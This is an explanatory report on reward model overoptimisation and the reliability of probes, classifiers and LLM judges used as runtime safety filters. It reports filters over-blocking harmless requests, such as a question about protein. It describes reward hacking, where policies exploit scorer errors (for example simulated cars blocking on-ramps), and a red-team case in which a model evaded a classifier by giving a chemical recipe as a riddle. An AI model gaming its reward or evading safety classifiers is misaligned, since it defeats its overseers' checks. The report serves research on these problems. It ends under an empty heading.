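# Reward model overoptimisation and the reliability of judges in runtime safety filtering

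## What are reward models, judges and runtime safety filters?

A runtime safety filter is a program that checks requests to an AI system, or the system's answers, while people are using it, and blocks those it rates as dangerous. Most such filters are machine-learning models that give a text a score. Developers use closely related models to train chatbots and to pick the best of several draft answers. All these models make mistakes, and a system optimised heavily for high scores tends to exploit them. The score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

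Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs filters of this kind on its strongest public model, Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request for offensive cybersecurity, biology that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. They check everything the model reads, so a web page or file can trigger a block even if the user's own message would not. The block can come before or during the answer. In most cases the service then hands the request to a less capable Claude model and tells the user. Anthropic describes the filters as intentionally broad and acknowledges that they stop some harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist set off the filter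 in June 2026 by asking the earlier Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" The same question got a normal answer a day later.

The model that writes the answers in such a service is called the policy. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, where a policy is whatever chooses the next action. Safety teams also use "policy" for the document that sets out what a model may and may not say. In this report, "policy" always means the language model, and "the rules" means the document.

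### The kinds of scorer

A probe is the scorer that needs the least compute. When a language model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. A probe takes some of those numbers and returns a score, often just a weighted sum. The policy computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their best probes performed about as well as a language model prompted to do the same job, with less than a ten-thousandth of the compute. A probe needs access to the policy's internals, so a company that rents its model from somebody else can't use one.

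A fast classifier is a separate model that takes the text itself as input and returns a safety score in a single pass. *GLiGuard* (2026) is a small one that, in the same pass, rates the safety of the prompt and of the response, assigns harm categories and identifies jailbreak strategies, which are ways of wording a request to get round a model's safeguards. Other fast classifiers are themselves language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model, to guard a much larger one. An earlier Anthropic system of this type increased the computing needed to run the service by 23%.

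A classifier's input matters as well as its size. Anthropic's earlier system examined requests and answers separately, and attackers beat it by having the model answer in riddles. For example, a recipe for hydrochloric acid became a way to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". Such an answer looks harmless to a classifier that receives only the answer. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a classifier that receives the request and answer together, and hired attackers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt, though the counts were small (13 against 2).

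An LLM judge is a general language model prompted or trained to assess text against written criteria. It takes the criteria and the text as input and gives its verdict in its reply. Kramár and colleagues estimate that checking every interaction with a judge about as capable as the policy can double the cost of the service.

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI released two open judges of this kind in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), each takes the developer's rules and the content to be classified, and returns a conclusion along with the reasoning that led to it. A developer can change the rules and have the judge apply the new version immediately. Reasoning judges are the slowest scorers of all because they generate their reasoning one token at a time. *RealGuard* (2026) reports 792 milliseconds per item for a guard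 that writes out its reasoning, against 57 for one of the same size (8 billion parameters) that carries out its intermediate steps internally. At OpenAI, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of all computing in some product launches. Researchers disagree about whether written reasoning improves accuracy. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained guards with and without it on the same data and found no gain, though Na suspects that current benchmarks are too easy to show one.

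Because some scorers cost much more to run than others, companies often arrange them in a cascade, where a cheap stage checks everything and passes only suspicious items to a more expensive one.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, which should be higher for answers that people would prefer. Developers usually build one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a number, so scoring an answer takes one pass through the model.

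Nobody supplies the numbers during training. Human labellers (or, increasingly, other models) see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one, because people find comparisons easier than grades and make them more reliably. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, links those choices to scores. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

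$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points 95%.

Training adjusts the model so that the choices the labellers really made become as probable as possible. For each pair, with $y_w$ the winner and $y_l$ the loser, the quantity to minimise is

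$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores one answer a point above another. If the labeller preferred the same answer, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and the training step changes the two scores more strongly and in the opposite direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

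The formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding 100 points to every answer to one prompt would leave the predicted preferences unchanged, so the raw score has no fixed zero and no fixed meaning from one prompt to the next. This does no harm when ranking answers to the same prompt, but a safety filter needs a cut-off that means the same thing for every request, and training on comparisons does not provide one. For example, the better of two dangerous answers can still get a high score. This is a reason for caution about using an ordinary reward model as a safety filter, though it is an inference from the formula rather than an experimental result.

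### How a safety classifier learns from labelled examples

Safety classifiers learn from individually labelled items. In the traditional method, as OpenAI describes it, developers label thousands of examples of safe and unsafe content according to a set of rules. The classifier receives only the labelled examples and must infer the rules from what the unsafe ones have in common. When the rules change, developers must retrain it.

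A probe of the simplest kind shows the mechanics. It computes $p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$, where $h$ is the list of activations, and $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset that training has to find. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the item is harmful. With a label $\ell$ of 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, training minimises the cross-entropy

$$-\big[\ell \log p + (1-\ell)\log(1-p)\big]$$

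If the estimated probability of harm is 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when the item is harmful and 2.30 when it is not. Confident mistakes produce a large loss, so training shifts the weights to avoid them. Larger classifiers have far more weights but can learn from the same loss.

A filter that has to stop an answer midway must produce a score at each token, but each label covers a whole conversation. Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's output over a sliding window of tokens during training, so that one odd word cannot cause an entire answer to be flagged.

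Unlike a reward model's score, $p$ is meant to be comparable across requests, but the comparison holds only as far as the requests resemble the training examples. Kramár and colleagues found that existing kinds of probe trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, so they designed new kinds to handle them.

### Four jobs for one scorer

A scorer can supply the reward in training. The policy generates answers, the scorer rates them, and the training algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. A scorer can also be used to choose among several of the policy's answers without changing the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) covers both uses for reward models. A scorer can also serve as a runtime filter, which allows or blocks content, or as an evaluator, which grades finished systems for a benchmark or safety test.

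An LLM judge often does the evaluating, even when the system being tested is a filter. To test whether hired attackers had broken their classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each forbidden question and count how many an answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an unprotected model. The measured strength of the filter therefore depends partly on the quality of the judge.

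Developers regularly use a scorer for a job other than the one it was tested for. LLM judges, for example, were first used for evaluation and later for training. The results can mislead, as Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation* describes for chat benchmarks that rely on LLM judges. Training on preferences reliably raised the scores without a proportional gain in real use, and developers learned that long answers did well. Two of the benchmarks eventually added a correction for length. Even if a judge agreed with people when tested on ordinary answers, using it as a reward leads the policy to produce answers selected for their appeal to that judge, which the earlier test did not include.

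Reusing a classifier for a new task can be reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues used a classifier built to check requests to check whole exchanges instead, without special training for the task. They then paid people to attack it in that role.

### Counting a filter's errors

A filter blocks an item when the classifier's score is above a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, it blocks an item scored 0.85 and passes one scored 0.75. A false alarm is a harmless item that the filter blocks, like the question about protein, and a miss is a harmful item that it passes. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks. If it blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests, recall is 90%, with 10 misses.

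Lowering the threshold raises recall but also adds false alarms, so the choice of threshold depends on which error is worse. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold so that the filter would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of both kinds of error, with the heaviest weight on false alarms.

Researchers compare classifiers without fixing a threshold by using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful items score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful item scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. Because the AUC averages over all thresholds,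 a classifier can have a high AUC and still perform poorly at the very low false-alarm rates that a public service needs.

The base rate is the share of items that are harmful, and it affects how many of a filter's blocks are wrong. If 100 of a million requests are harmful, a filter with 90% recall and a 0.1% false alarm rate on harmless requests catches 90 harmful requests and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten blocks are wrong. On a test set in which half the items are harmful, only about one in 900 of the same filter's blocks would be wrong.

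The term "false positive" can refer to opposite errors in the literature. In papers on filtering, such as that of Kramár and colleagues, a positive is a harmful item, so a false positive is a harmless item that the filter flags. In papers on judges that serve as rewards, a positive is often a correct answer, so a false positive is a bad answer that the judge accepts. Below, a "false alarm" is a harmless item that a filter flags, a "miss" is a harmful item that a filter accepts, and a "wrong acceptance" is a bad answer that a judge accepts when serving as a reward.

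### Measuring optimisation

The simplest way to optimise against a scorer is best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If a policy gets a question right half the time and the scorer always ranks right answers above wrong ones, best-of-2 succeeds 75% of the time and best-of-4 about 94%. If the scorer only rewards length, best-of-n selects for length just as strongly.

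KL divergence measures how far such a procedure, or a course of training, has moved the policy from where it started. For a starting policy $\pi_0$ and an optimised policy $\pi$ it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, taken over answers sampled from the optimised policy. It is zero if the policy is unchanged, and is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. If the policy in the example has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong, best-of-2 gives a divergence of 0.13 nats and best-of-4 gives 0.46.

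Experiments on overoptimisation track two scores as this distance grows. The proxy score comes from the scorer that the policy is optimising against. The gold score stands in for true quality, often because asking people at every step would cost too much. The general expectation comes from Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Exploiting the scorer's errors to get a high score is called reward hacking. Overoptimisation begins when a higher proxy score goes with a lower gold score. In experiments with reward models, the gold score typically rises to a peak and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing.

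## Why can a score keep rising while true quality falls?

A scorer can rank nearly all of a policy's ordinary answers correctly and still be dangerous to optimise against, because optimisation favours the highest-scoring answer, which may be a rare one that the scorer overrates.

### An example with three answers

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example in which a policy can give a good, fair or poor answer to a prompt. True quality is the probability that a user would find the answer acceptable. The proxy score weights true quality at 60% and a spurious feature at 40%. Users do not value this feature, but it raised scores in the preference data.

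| Answer | Probability | True quality | Spurious feature | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Poor | 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The scorer looks reliable on ordinary samples from this policy. The correlation between proxy score and quality is about 0.88, because 98% of the answers are good or fair and the scorer correctly ranks good above fair. More often than not, a test on 30 sampled answers would include no poor ones.

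Now apply best-of-n. It returns the poor answer if at least one of the n draws is poor, which has probability $1 - 0.98^n$. It returns the fair answer only if every draw is fair, with probability $0.49^n$. In all other cases it returns the good answer. Weighting each answer's quality and score by these probabilities gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}] = 0.4 + 0.5\,(0.98^n) - 0.3\,(0.49^n)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{proxy}] = 0.64 - 0.02\,(0.98^n) - 0.14\,(0.49^n)$$

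| n | Chance of the poor answer | Expected quality | Expected proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.743 | 0.552 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.844 | 0.613 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.808 | 0.624 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.741 | 0.626 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.466 | 0.637 |

The first few draws mostly get rid of the fair answer, whose share drops from 49% to 6% by n = 4. After that there is almost nothing left to gain, but every further draw is another chance to draw the poor answer. Quality peaks at n = 4, drops below its starting level at n = 19 and approaches 0.4. The proxy score rises throughout, though it gains only 0.024 between n = 4 and n = 100, while quality loses 0.378.

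Gans's own calculation is for training. To keep the policy near its starting point $\pi_0$, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the KL divergence times a constant $\lambda$. The policy that maximises this penalised reward gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}$, where $r(y)$ is the proxy score, so a smaller $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. With the same three answers, quality peaks at about 0.86 when $\lambda$ is near 0.03, and falls below its starting level once $\lambda$ drops under about 0.008. The penalty has to become very weak before quality starts to fall because the poor answer's proxy score is only 0.02 points higher than the good one's. The size of that gap doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the ranking.

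### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, sort failures of this type into four kinds, which often occur together.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for luck, or for whatever else the measure picks up. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. The team will probably do better than one picked at random, but it will not get the best players.

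In extremal Goodhart, optimisation leads to cases unlike those in which people observed the link between measure and goal. Sometimes the measure only ever approximated the goal in ordinary cases. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after extra words have stopped helping. In other cases the relationship changes past some point, as when the wind exceeds what a gauge can measure and the gauge starts to read low. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply. The three-answer example is extremal because score and quality agree over the common answers but diverge at the highest scores.

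Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to improve an outcome by changing a measure that correlates with it but does not cause it. For example, a teacher who changes the grades in the register does not improve anyone's learning. Similarly, suppose well-informed writers tend to be right and to cite sources, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with citations. Selecting human answers with citations would then find good answers, but training a policy to add citations would not make it better informed.

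In adversarial Goodhart, another party with different goals knows or guesses the measure and works against it. The hired attackers who got a model to answer in riddles are an example, since the riddles lowered the classifier's score without making the chemistry less dangerous. Experiments on reward models usually include no such opponent, so applying their results to attacks on a runtime filter requires an inference.

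### Why noise alone disappoints but does not harm

The regressional case has an exact solution for the expected true quality of an answer with score $c$. Let $X$ be the answer's true quality and $Z$ the scorer's error, so that the proxy score is $\hat{X} = X + Z$. Assume that $X$ and $Z$ are independent and normally distributed.

For jointly normal quantities, the expected value of one given the other lies on a straight line through their means, with slope $\mathrm{Cov}(X,\hat{X})/\mathrm{Var}(\hat{X})$. Independence makes the covariance of $X$ with $X+Z$ equal to $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, and makes the variance of the sum equal to the sum of the variances. Therefore

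$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{X} = c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\,\big(c - \mathbb{E}[\hat{X}]\big)$$

If quality and error both have mean 0 and variance 1, expected quality is half the score, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5. Best-of-4 then gives an average score of 1.46 and an average quality of 0.73, best-of-100 gives 3.55 and 1.77, and best-of-1,000 gives 4.58 and 2.29. Anyone who takes the scores at face value overestimates quality by more as the number of draws grows, but each extra draw still raises average quality. Expected quality is always a positive fraction of the score, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Someone who knows the two variances can calculate that fraction and correct the overestimate.

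An error that is the same for every answer does even less harm. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that best-of-n cannot lower quality in this case, because the error doesn't change the ranking of the answers. In training with a KL penalty, a constant error multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1. A scorer that rates every answer a hundred points too high is therefore safe to optimise, whereas optimising the scorer in the three-answer example leads to a collapse even though its error never exceeds 0.28.

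### What makes quality fall

The damage depends on which answers the scorer overrates. Wahi works through an example in which a policy has five possible outputs. The most common output is worthless and makes up half of all samples, and average quality starts at 0.31. When one scorer overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of samples, best-of-n raises quality to 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10 as n grows. When another scorer overrates the common worthless output, quality falls immediately, to 0.18 at n = 2. So quality rises before it falls when the scorer is right about common answers and wrong about rare ones, since mild optimisation seldom reaches the rare ones.

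For the same reason, the distance a policy has moved is an imperfect guide to the damage. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and equally worthless, but the scorer overrates one of them by one point, so the average overestimate is 0.33. Shifting the policy 0.28 nats away from that output cuts the average overestimate to 0.15, while shifting it only 0.013 nats towards that output raises the average to 0.40.

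Training can also take a policy into situations that hardly ever came up before, which researchers call distribution shift. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studied a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true goal was to cut total commuting time, and the proxy was average speed. When people drive normally, higher average speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. But the cars trained on average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so that traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward fell from about −2,300 to −57,000. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so ordinary traffic would not have revealed this flaw in the proxy.

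Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model, using a large reward model as the gold scorer and a smaller one as the proxy. Training on the proxy without a penalty cut the gold score from 16.37 to 9.16. With the best KL penalty they tried, training instead raised it slightly, to 16.81.

#### Heavy-tailed error

The size of the largest errors matters too. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, unlike height. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if a policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed, there is another policy with an arbitrarily high average proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the first.

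Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so one answer in a million scores above 100. A policy that gives such answers one time in a hundred gains about 1.5 points on average, at a divergence of about 0.08 nats. One answer in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that gives those answers one time in ten thousand also gains about 1.5 points on average, but its divergence is only 0.002 nats. The divergence does not shrink this way with a light-tailed distribution. If the chance of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, policies with the same two thresholds and frequencies each gain about 1 point, at a divergence of roughly 1 nat.

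A policy this close to its starting point gives almost the same answers as before, so if true quality is light-tailed, average quality has barely changed and the enormous score is nearly all error. A KL penalty is therefore unreliable when errors are heavy-tailed. But the theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think training without a cap on the divergence would more likely increase both the score and the divergence, in which case quality might still improve.

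Heavy tails also create an exception to the rule that independent noise never causes a decline in quality. Suppose we keep only answers that score above a threshold, and steadily raise the threshold. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality, average quality eventually returns to its starting level, losing any early improvement, because extremely high scores then come mostly from single huge errors. Quality cannot fall below its starting level in this way. When two answers have the same error, the better one scores higher, so selecting on the score never favours worse answers.

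Real reward models may not have the heavy-tailed errors that cause this problem. Kwa and colleagues examined two models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring tens of thousands of random or model-written texts. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would diverge from the original model by 13 nats and gain about 0.02 points, far too little to justify so large a change. Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts.

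#### Error that depends on quality

If the errors are light-tailed, independent noise cannot explain why gold scores fall in experiments. Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline to dependence between error and quality, meaning that the answers the scorer overrates most also tend to be worse. In the three-answer example, the scorer underrates the good answer by 0.28 and the fair one by 0.12, and overrates the poor one by 0.24.

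Optimisation can fail even with an unbiased scorer if the size of its errors depends on the quality of the answer. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling answers have any error. The very highest scores then go mostly to middling answers with large positive errors, which outscore excellent answers that the scorer rates accurately.

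El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart effect, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. They tie the difference to the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that error and quality are independent, and the picture changes. When both are normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ for quality and error and covariance $c$, the expected quality of answers that score above a high threshold $m$ is approximately

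$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

Setting $c = 0$ gives the fraction in the regressional formula. As long as quality varies more than error does, the fraction stays positive and quality keeps rising, whatever the covariance. Meanwhile, the correlation between score and quality among the selected answers shrinks towards zero, so a score that no longer distinguishes the top answers is not necessarily doing harm.

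In their other example, quality falls below its starting level. Quality averages 1 before optimisation and can't go below 0, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest for the worst answers. If the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^2$, answers that score above 20 have an average quality of about 0.0025. A lighter tail makes quality fall faster here, which is the opposite of what we would expect if heavy tails were the whole problem. This suggests that heavy tails can wipe out the gains from optimisation, but that quality falls below its starting level only when errors favour bad answers.

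### How good would a scorer have to be?

One might hope to build a scorer that leaves things out but never rewards a change for the worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

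where $J$ is a policy's expected reward. In words, a move from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ would raise the score and lower the true value. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

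That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time has a proxy value of 0.5 and a true value of 0.5, while cleaning the kitchen every time has a proxy value of 0 and a true value of 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including randomised ones, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same value. Considering only near-optimal policies does not remove the problem.

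With a finite list of policies, some useful unhackable proxy nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the condition for this. The policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy takes each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line, which is a stricter requirement than two of the policies behaving differently. If they do all lie on one line, a linear reward can only keep the order of the policies, reverse it or make them all equal. But a language model picks its words at random, with probabilities that training can adjust by any amount, so the result about randomising policies is probably the better guide. Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable".

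Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. The definition ignores how likely the optimiser is to find policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. For example, a reward for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, though a dishwashing robot is unlikely to find that policy during training.

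Laidlaw and colleagues propose a looser standard, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts. A scorer counts as a reasonable proxy if its scores correlate with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, even if they are very wrong elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the starting policy. In the three-answer example, best-of-10 is past the peak in true reward but does not yet count as reward hacking by this standard, whereas best-of-19 does.

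This definition leads to a guarantee. Write $\rho$ for the correlation under the starting policy, $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of each reward there, and $\Delta$ for the change in average reward from the starting policy to the optimised one. For single answers, the bound is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right] - 1$$

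Like KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures distance from the starting policy, but it grows much faster when a rare answer becomes common. The true reward is guaranteed to improve if the gain in proxy score exceeds the divergence term.

For the three answers, the bound is close to the real change in quality. At n = 4 it guarantees a rise of at least 0.078, and the real rise is 0.101. At n = 100 it allows a loss of up to 0.299, and the real loss is 0.277. But to use the bound, a developer needs the correlation, which in practice has to be estimated from a sample of ordinary answers. If the sample contains only good and fair answers, the estimated correlation is exactly 1, the divergence term becomes zero, and the formula appears to show that any amount of optimisation is safe.

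## How much optimisation can a reward model take, and what raises the limit?

Researchers can find the point where overoptimisation begins by optimising a policy against a reward model in small steps and scoring the results with a more trustworthy measure. A sample of ordinary answers can't show where that point is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, and many later studies copy its design.

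### The first measurements

The gold scorer was a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Gao and colleagues used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, which the policy had written in response to a broad range of prompts. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n with n up to 60,000.

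They measured optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting policy, which has a simple formula for best-of-n. Rank all the answers that the policy could give by proxy score, and let $u$ be the share that score lower than a given answer. If no two answers tie, a single draw is equally likely to land anywhere between $u = 0$ and $u = 1$. The best of n draws has the density $n u^{n-1}$, so the divergence is

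$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The formula gives 1.4 nats for best-of-10, 5.9 for best-of-1,000 and 10 for best-of-60,000. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) note in *Helping or Herding?* that it is only an upper bound when answers can tie. For a policy with only two equally likely answers, one right and one wrong, the formula gives 0.64 nats for best-of-4, while the true figure is 0.46.

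With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, and the gold score $R$ set to zero at the start, two formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much the gold score gains per unit of distance early on, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain erodes. Gao and colleagues attribute the erosion mainly to extremal Goodhart, which happens when the policy moves away from the answers the proxy was trained on. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, because its slope is infinite at zero distance.

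Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta^2}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}^* = e^{2(\alpha/\beta - 1)}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

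With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which corresponds to about 147 draws. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million draws. If $\beta$ doubles to 0.5, the peak comes at 1 nat, after six draws.

The peak in reinforcement learning is far more sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$, halving $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from 7.4 to 403 nats. A developer who estimates $\beta$ from the early part of a training run could badly misjudge when to stop.

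The smooth curves are also averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", one small proxy chose "A sponge" from 10 draws, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 draws it chose a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. From 30,000 draws it chose a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

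### What moves the peak

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, and in reinforcement learning a single $\alpha$ fitted every size. More recent evidence suggests that increasing the scorer's size keeps helping even when it is larger than the policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 4-billion-parameter creative-writing policy against LLM judges of up to 14 billion parameters. The largest gains came from judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning.

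More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a test loss of 0.693. Training on new comparisons helped more than repeating the same ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, four passes to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

A larger policy exploited the proxy's errors no faster than a smaller one. The policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that their laws may break down for policies capable of deliberately manipulating a scorer. Today's policies are far more capable than those of 2022, so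 this result is weak evidence that a stronger policy does no extra harm.

The KL divergence that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and to reach the point of overoptimisation. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

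Gao and colleagues also tested the usual safeguard in training, a penalty on KL divergence. At a given distance, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its only benefit was to stop the policy sooner, as ending training early would have done. This fits the language-model experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, where a well-chosen penalty turned a large loss into a small gain, because a run that ends before the peak does better than one that goes far past it. Gao and colleagues caution that their result may depend on their training settings.

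All these measurements rely on a gold scorer that is itself a reward model and may share some of the proxy's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues checked for this by evaluating their policies with both a model trained on the same preference data as the proxies and a general language model that was not trained on those data. The general model's scores revealed more reward hacking. Experiments that use a gold scorer related to the proxy may therefore place the peak too late.

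### How much more data can buy

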